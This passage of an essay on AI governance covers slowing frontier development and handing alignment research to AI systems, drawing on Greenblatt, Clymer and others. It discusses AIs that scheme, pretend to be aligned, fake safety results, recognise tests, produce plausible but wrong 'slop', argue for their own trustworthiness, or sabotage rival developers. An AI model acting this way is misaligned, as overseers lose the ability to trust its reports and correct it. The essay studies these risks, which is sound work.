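The delay still weakens a developer's position if rivals continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an openly hostile account, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic may already have lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

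In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models may work on capabilities is far too short. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90.

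### Trying to slow down together

Employees of these companies had already asked governments for help. In July, more than 1,300 people from every American frontier AI company signed an open letter on the automation of AI research. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They were asking for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

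On 12 September, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Within days, the endorsements led to an antitrust suit that accuses the companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

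Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a promise by four companies to hold back better products can look like a cartel. Some in the industry want an exemption for work on safety, but officials are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

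Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains what companies can probably do without an antitrust exemption. Since 2014, American enforcers have said that companies may share technical information about cyber threats if they do it carefully, and that policy could serve as a model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. The policy doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, so companies have the least legal certainty about the kind of cooperation that would give people more time.

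A government could solve this by setting the pace itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September, does not set a pace. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These might improve a company's safety work at its current speed, but the accord is voluntary.

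*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that by 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. That day Amodei called for legislation, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Under their proposal, laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

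In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command. He stressed that they would go on competing (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Nothing he listed would limit the speed of development, though an incident channel could help build the trust needed for such a limit.

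### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, gives a numerical example of why a company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make the world less safe.

An agreement could change this, provided that the company trusts its rival. Suppose, to add an invented number, that the chance rises to 90% if both slow down. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps its word, and assume that the rival gets there first if it doesn't. Slowing down is then the better choice if:

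0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8, so p > 2/3

To justify slowing down, the company needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down too. Verification can raise this probability, p, even if the companies don't like each other. The example also assumes the company is right that it is safer than its rival. If both companies believe this about themselves, at least one is wrong, but neither will slow down.

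According to Anthropic's June report, an effective agreement to pause would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would need to settle in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. The report compares this to arms control and finds compliance harder to verify, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that have many legitimate purposes. Developers would also have a very strong incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued could take the lead.

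The largest training runs would probably be the easiest to inspect, since they need huge data centres. Smaller experiments are easier to hide and can also make AI more capable. Rodriguez gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A treaty that limited only the largest runs would allow this kind of research to continue.

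A rule that people must understand their safety techniques would be even harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips without knowing anything about alignment, but testing understanding would require them to question a rival's researchers about some of its most valuable secrets. Governments could more realistically agree to limit training and leave each country to make sure its own researchers use the extra time well.

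### The case against slowing down

The most obvious drawback of slowing down is that people would wait longer for the benefits of better AI. Fist and Khan mention new cures and abundant robotic labour. If a slowdown delays the discovery of a lifesaving treatment by a year, patients it could have saved will die. Rodriguez answers that people have barely begun to use the AI they have, and that today's models could still transform medicine and science during a slowdown. That makes the delay less harmful, but some discoveries may need a better model.

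Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic likewise warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. thezvi thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow a slowdown, and that the United States can also restrain China in other ways, such as controls on chip exports. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether Amodei disagrees with supporters of a pause mostly about verification and enforcement, or would oppose a pause even with better inspections.

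The danger may also be further away than the companies believe. Fist and Khan say it is still unclear how much automation speeds up AI progress. Limits such as scarce hardware and data, which Lermen's simple model ignores, could keep progress at its present rate even if AI takes over more of the research. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR model in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that date is right and little goes wrong before then, a severe slowdown in 2027 would come years too early. But people may lose track of the research before AI automates everything, as the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic suggests.

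Some critics worry more about the regulators than about the AI. Schulman thought the most serious flaw in his own leash proposal was that officials would feel pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. His example was the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would make the regulator a single point of failure, and that Amodei doesn't say who would hold the officials accountable.

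Regulation could also protect the companies that are asking for it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and companies with many small custom models can't. A law could avoid much of this by applying only to the most capable models. But Le Pogam objects to this too, because the few companies it covered would have the most influence over the rules. Ya Libnan adds that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

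Finally, the American government may refuse. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This could change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development. Meanwhile, Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. States can regulate companies in their jurisdiction but can't negotiate a slowdown with China.

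### Preparing without slowing yet

Fist and Khan take these objections seriously but still want the government to prepare, though they don't argue that it should slow AI now. They want it to take steps that would make a slowdown possible later if one is needed, and that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

Their main reason is that a government may get very little warning. Claude Mythos's hacking ability shocked officials, and Fist and Khan can't rule out that automated research would produce jumps of that size every week, or even every day. By then it would be too late to start working out how to inspect a data centre. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control regimes, and the trust between the countries involved, took decades to build. The company has promised to work with others on systems for verifying a slowdown.

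Preparation also has drawbacks. Le Pogam's objection applies to a regulator with the power to stop AI even if it never uses that power, and inspections would require companies to reveal more about their work. But governments can develop inspection methods and settle the antitrust question before giving anyone the power to stop AI development. Both steps would be useful even for a short slowdown, and neither requires a company to give up any of its lead while its competitors continue.

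## Handing alignment research to AIs without understanding it

If nobody slows AI research down and better explanations don't make it easy enough to follow, people could stop trying to follow it. Under this approach, which researchers call deference, AI systems would do the alignment research and judge the results themselves, and people would rely on evidence that those systems are trustworthy.

AI companies already expect something like this handoff, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The article quotes Jan Leike, who hopes for a model as good as people at alignment research "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". Carlsmith also thinks people should try extremely hard to automate the work, despite the many ways it could fail. But automating research doesn't by itself require people to stop judging it.

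### Two early proposals

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024) describes the problem as "handing off trust". Researchers would first align AI systems somewhat smarter than people but still built much like today's. He compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. If the researchers came to trust these systems, millions of copies would work out how to align far more capable ones.

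Aschenbrenner sees a difficulty in having AI systems report on alignment science when nobody is sure that the systems are aligned themselves. He wants extremely high confidence before each large step up in capability, and thinks developers should eventually treat approving the next generation as seriously as launching a military operation. He doesn't say what evidence should persuade developers, but lists that question among the highest priorities for research.

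Joshua Clymer led the group that wanted a company's staff to "fully understand" how it makes its AI safe. In the same year, he described how people might stop understanding this. His *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) proposes handing over a task once AI agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people who would otherwise do it. The agents would only have to do better than people, who make mistakes, leak secrets and seek their colleagues' approval.

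This is a lower standard than perfect alignment, and it may be too low. If people and agents would both probably fail, a developer who chooses the agents because they are slightly better will probably still fail. The developer can use the comparison to decide who should do the work, but not whether the work is safe enough to continue.

In the comments on his essay, Clymer describes a chain of handovers. A developer trains an AI to do three months of work as a top researcher would. Copies of that AI build and check a successor that can do six months of such work, that successor builds one that can do a year's, and so on. Eight doublings turn three months into 64 years. Because each step is small, Clymer expects good behaviour to carry over unless a successor is only pretending to be aligned.

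Small risks could still add up over eight handovers, but Clymer hopes the AIs would notice and fix errors along the way. One commenter objected that several researchers working for three months can't always do what one researcher does in six, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably very inefficient, and said he had meant it to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers.

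### What the AIs would have to do well

Ryan Greenblatt gives a much more detailed account in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. He defines full deference as trusting AI systems with everything, without safeguards that would hold if the systems turned against people. The AIs would still have to obey an official human process that can correct them or shut them down. People would also still make long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world.

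The AIs would have to do all of the following without people checking the results:

- align the next generation of AI
- strengthen any abilities that this work needs and that would otherwise lag behind
- deal with outside dangers, including rival AIs and biological weapons
- gain more time for safety work
- decide which of these jobs matters most, and when to make AI more capable

Few of these jobs have a clear test of success, so skill at coding and running experiments isn't enough. Greenblatt also wants the AIs to have good judgement on questions where they get little or no feedback. They should roughly match the top human safety experts in judgement and ability, and they must stay at that level as they work. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy would do more than twelve years of work in three months.

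Human experts disagree about alignment, so it isn't obvious whose judgement the AIs should match. Greenblatt thinks matching any one of many thoughtful experts would be good enough. His examples include Kokotajlo and Soares, who disagree with each other a great deal. He expects that AIs with worse judgement within this range might take several times longer to do the work, but that this wouldn't greatly raise the risk if they had a moderate amount of time.

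An AI that reasoned like Soares would probably advise the developer to stop building more powerful AI, and the developer might not listen. Greenblatt also worries that a company might reject advice to slow down because it thinks the AI is biased towards safety, or because its leaders would accept a sizeable risk of disaster to be the ones who build superintelligence. It might train the AI not to say that the company has been reckless, which would damage the honesty and judgement that deference depends on.

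### Why an imperfect start might be enough

Greenblatt doesn't expect the first AIs to be perfect, but he hopes they will be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, with each generation improving on the last. He calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Clymer compares it to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one.

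A toy model with invented numbers shows how a small difference at the start could matter. Suppose an AI has f faults. Its successor inherits them and gains ten new ones, and then the AIs find and fix some of the total. An AI without faults would fix 80%, but every fault lowers that share by one percentage point, until the AIs fix nothing at all:

faults in the next generation = (f + 10) × (0.2 + f/100), where the second factor is never more than 1

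| Faults at the handover | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 5 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | 56 | 42 | 22 |
| 75 | 81 | 101 | 121 |

The edge of the basin is at about 67 faults, so an AI with 60 eventually does almost as well as one with 20, while one with 75 gets steadily worse. The AIs with 60 and 75 faults might look much the same in tests before the handover.

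The model also assumes that the AIs can recognise every kind of fault. If all the AIs are blind to ten of the faults, those ten will remain however many generations follow. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to get into.

### Why not wait for a smarter AI

Greenblatt prefers to hand over safety research and strategy when AI is only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate them, rather than wait for an AI that is much more capable than people and could do a better job. He thinks this minimum is no higher than the level of top human experts. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme, and their work is harder for people to oversee. A weaker AI would also do less harm if somebody stole it, and a developer has a better chance of keeping it under control while preparing for the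 handover.

A smarter AI would work faster, but Greenblatt thinks speed matters little because people would need at least a few months to make the handover safe. If the research left after the handover would take humans a year, an AI working at 20 times human speed would finish it in 18 days and one working at 500 times in less than a day, so the faster AI would save less than three weeks. The argument is weaker if the research would take humans ten years, because the slower AI would need six months. But the slower AI could spend part of that time working out whether it is safe to build a faster one.

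Greenblatt would like companies to slow down and prepare the handover well. But they may be tempted to keep postponing it while they make their AI more powerful, because handing over sounds more frightening than training a stronger model. He thinks that delaying the handover without slowing down would make things worse.

An AI capable enough to take over alignment research may be too capable to be fairly safe. The field offers few examples to learn from, so the AI might have to learn from limited evidence as well as top experts do. An AI with that ability could also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might soon be vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that AIs won't need this ability, but he isn't confident, and the chance that they will is one reason he thinks deferring to AIs might be much less attractive than other options.

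### A month of lead time

After the handover, the AIs would have to keep safety in step with growing capabilities. Greenblatt compares the research effort needed to keep an AI of a given capability level inside the basin with the effort needed to reach that level. He calls the ratio of the first to the second the "deference-goodness tax". It could be negligible if researchers had already found a method that works at every level, or safety could take ten times as much effort as capabilities.

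The tax determines how much lead time the AIs need. Suppose that at full speed they would take three months to become capable enough to deal with any rival's AI, and that extra effort translates directly into extra time:

| Tax | Lead time needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days |
| 33% | 1 month |
| 100% | 3 months |
| 1,000% | 30 months |

With a one-month lead, the AIs could accept a tax of about a third. They might also gain time as they went, for example by persuading governments to act, negotiating with foreign rivals or even sabotaging them. Sharing safety methods with other developers would also help by making their AI less dangerous.

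Greenblatt thinks the AIs would have a "pretty high chance" of managing the risks, given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as a month. He tentatively puts that chance at more than 90%. This figure is a judgement, and it isn't the chance that deference works, because it covers only what happens after a successful start. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that the AIs aren't scheming and, if they aren't, a 70% chance that they are good enough to be inside the basin. The overall chance of success is then about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 50%.

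The month also comes on top of preparation time. Greenblatt wants developers to use most of their lead before the handover. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a developer might have only two or three months to test and improve the AIs before it has to trust them.

### What has to be true first

Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data, that nobody can hijack the AIs later, and that the AIs don't behave differently because they know they are in a test. He makes these assumptions to study the remaining problems, and doesn't claim the assumptions are easy to satisfy. He thinks ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident that a handover will go well. The assumption about tests already fails for some current models, such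 as GPT-6 Astra.

Even if all these assumptions hold, someone still has to find out whether the AIs do good work on tasks that people can't check. A developer that expects the AIs to work for five months after the handover, at 50 times human speed, could first give them a one-month trial project. The trial would cover about four years of work at human speed, and the AIs would then have to stay reliable for only five times as long as they had in the trial.

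But people would then have to judge four years of research. For work that depends on difficult concepts, Greenblatt thinks this could take them many months or even years. He proposes to learn what he can from easier cases:

1. The developer trains several versions of an AI. Some learn from careful graders, and others from graders who have less time or see only short tasks.
2. The best available graders then compare how the versions behave on harder work that these graders can still judge.
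3. If the versions with worse graders behave nearly as well, the quality of grading doesn't seem to matter much. The developer then has some reason to expect good behaviour on work that even the best graders can't judge.

The last step is an extrapolation, and it could fail if something changes once the work is too hard for everyone. Developers could also test the AIs on unpublished research by people, because the AIs couldn't have seen the answers. Greenblatt suggests using research held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, much of which is probably similar to the research that is hardest to check.

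Greenblatt expects "a huge mess" if a developer has to do all this in a few months. Having a few years would make it much easier. He says that deferring to AIs in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be far better, which supports slowing down. He recommends rushed deference only for a developer that can't get more time, as probably its best strategy.

### Handing over only part of the work

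A developer can hand over alignment research in stages, choosing how much of the work people still check and how many safeguards to keep in case the AI is misaligned. For example, it might accept an agent's findings without checking them but still block the agent from using the internet.

Suppose a company has 25 alignment researchers who each work 160 hours a month, which gives 4,000 hours in total. Its agents produce 1,000 results a month, and a researcher needs 40 hours to understand one. Understanding all of them would take 40,000 hours, so the company divides the work:

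| Type of result | Results per month | What people do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and experiment code | 900 | Accept them if automatic tests show the intended effect | 0 |
| New tests for lying and scheming | 60 | Understand every test | 2,400 |
| Arguments about what the tests show for the next model | 40 | Understand every argument | 1,600 |

The researchers keep the work they need to judge the agents. They don't understand the new training methods, but they understand how the company would find out if a method had made a model dishonest. Agents have also done best in experiments where people had defined a good measure, so the company is handing over the work it has the most evidence that agents can do.

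The division is risky because a training method that nobody has studied might only teach models to recognise the tests. The researchers could reduce this risk by fully studying a random sample of the 900 methods, but each one would take 40 hours away from their other work.

The division also works only for a while. If the agents become ten times as productive, the tests and arguments alone would need 40,000 hours a month. The company would then have to slow down, make the results easier to understand, or hand more over to AIs.

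People could instead keep only the major strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks this makes sense for a time if the AIs are reliable at everything else, but he is unsure whether it would much reduce how trustworthy the AIs need to be. There is reason to doubt that it would, because if people don't understand the research they use to decide whether to train the next model, they depend heavily on the AIs that explain it to them.

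### Research that only looks sound

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth on how a handover could fail without any scheming. In his scenario, a company asks an early AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", a solution that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely build a superintelligence to test the solution, so it adopts the solution and lets the AI improve itself. People notice the mistake too late, if at all.

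An AI could learn to do capabilities research very well and still produce safety ideas that sound good but don't work, because capabilities research has clearer scores. A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* asks why such an AI would be able to improve itself at all, since its ideas for making AI more capable should fail too. This would be reassuring if the two kinds of research were equally easy to test. Correct proofs in mathematics show that an AI can do sound work, but proofs can be checked, so they don't show that it will do sound work where nobody can check.

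Yudkowsky puts a similar objection to Clymer in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*. He asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones can train an AI whose arguments they should trust. In his example, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy believes in 2020 that human-level AI will arrive around 2050, and wants an AI that would tell it if this belief were groundless. But whenever it asks for criticism, its judges give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about, so an AI that learns from those judges will learn to reassure them.

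Clymer's answer is to reward good ways of reaching conclusions instead of the conclusions themselves. He explains it in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025):

1. Developers give AI agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment.
2. The graders score how well the agents respond to new evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
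3. Developers check the result with information they have held back. For example, they might train agents only on data from before 2020 and see whether they can predict later events and rediscover later findings.
4. Several agents, each trained slightly differently, then research a question such as whether to release a model, debate it and give a combined answer.

This deals with part of Yudkowsky's objection. The judges in his example could reward an agent for reasoning well about student loans, and the agent might then reach a conclusion about AI that they would have rejected. But the judges may also have blind spots about what good reasoning looks like, and those would carry over to every subject. Clymer accepts that the method fails if agents learn to seek approval and only appear to seek the truth.

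Good conduct in one job may also be weak evidence of ability in another. A commenter on Clymer's first essay imagines putting a kind and well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. If the musician made terrible decisions, that wouldn't mean the kindness had been an act. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that the agents were as skilled as top human experts. That is a fair answer, but it brings back the problem of measuring skill on tasks that nobody can check.

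### Inherited faults and growing trust

Transformer compares each generation of AI training the next to a game of telephone. An instruction to check work carefully might gradually become an instruction to make it look carefully checked. In the same article, Seth Herd of the Astera Institute says today's models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. Greenblatt adds that training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it.

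Greenblatt's basin is meant to answer this worry, since good enough AIs would repair the faults they inherit. Clymer also suggests a varied population of AIs that go wrong at different times and monitor one another. However, similar models tend to share blind spots. The tendency Greenblatt describes is especially harmful because the AIs can't correct faults they have learned not to mention.

People may also trust the AIs too soon. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AIs near human level might go well at first and make people complacent. They would then have little margin for error if the methods suddenly failed on more capable systems. After an AI has done a thousand checkable tasks well, people will be inclined to trust it with one they can't check, but its record may only show that it does well when people can check its work.

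The same essay proposes a test like Bowkis and colleagues', in which researchers look for faults planted in AI outputs. If they missed fairly simple faults, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. But the author thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its present form.

### One decision instead of thousands

If deferring to AIs worked, people wouldn't have to understand the thousands of techniques that AIs develop afterwards. But they would still have to judge whether the first AIs were ready, which would require understanding the tests for scheming, the evidence that good behaviour carries over to work people can't check, and the reasons to think that the AIs would correct their own faults. Human understanding would therefore matter mostly before the handover.

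Studying one AI closely has advantages. A hundred researchers who studied it for six months would put 50 person-years of work into a single question, whereas a researcher who has to keep up with many techniques might have a week for each. The AI would also be near human level, so people could follow much more of its work than they could of a superintelligence's.

But the question calls for an overall safety assessment, the kind of judgement people are most likely to get wrong. Mistakes would also matter more. If people misjudge one technique out of a thousand, another may make up for it, but misjudging the AIs they hand over to would affect all the research that follows. Greenblatt wants the AIs to keep reviewing how the handover is going and to bring people back if necessary. By then, however, those people might be out of practice and years behind the research.

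People could ask an AI to help them decide. One of Clymer's strategies is to let an AI adviser run experiments on whether the developer should trust it, and then ask for its answer. Greenblatt would also let the AIs argue their case, but would give it less weight because they might be misaligned and trying to persuade people. Their case can help people who are able to find its faults, but anyone else would already need to trust the AIs to believe it.

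As with slowing down, the right decision depends on what rivals would do. A handover with a 60% chance of going well is better than letting a less careful rival hand over first with a 30% chance, but an agreement that gave everyone two more years for research could be better still. Greenblatt even says that with very little time left, it could make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming. Human understanding could help persuade a government to provide the extra two years, but it wouldn't make a handover to such AIs safe.

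A developer might also hand alignment research over to AIs without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, while a person still presses a button to approve each release. The agents would do as much work as 5,000 people working eight-hour days, and if they were faking safety results, the person wouldn't know. By Clymer's definition, the developer would already have "passed the buck" to the agents.

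*Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests that governance might have to set a limit just before a handover. To make that point visible, a developer could keep a list of the research that named people must still understand before it trains a new model. The developer would then have to treat removing anything from the list as a handover and justify the removal with evidence.
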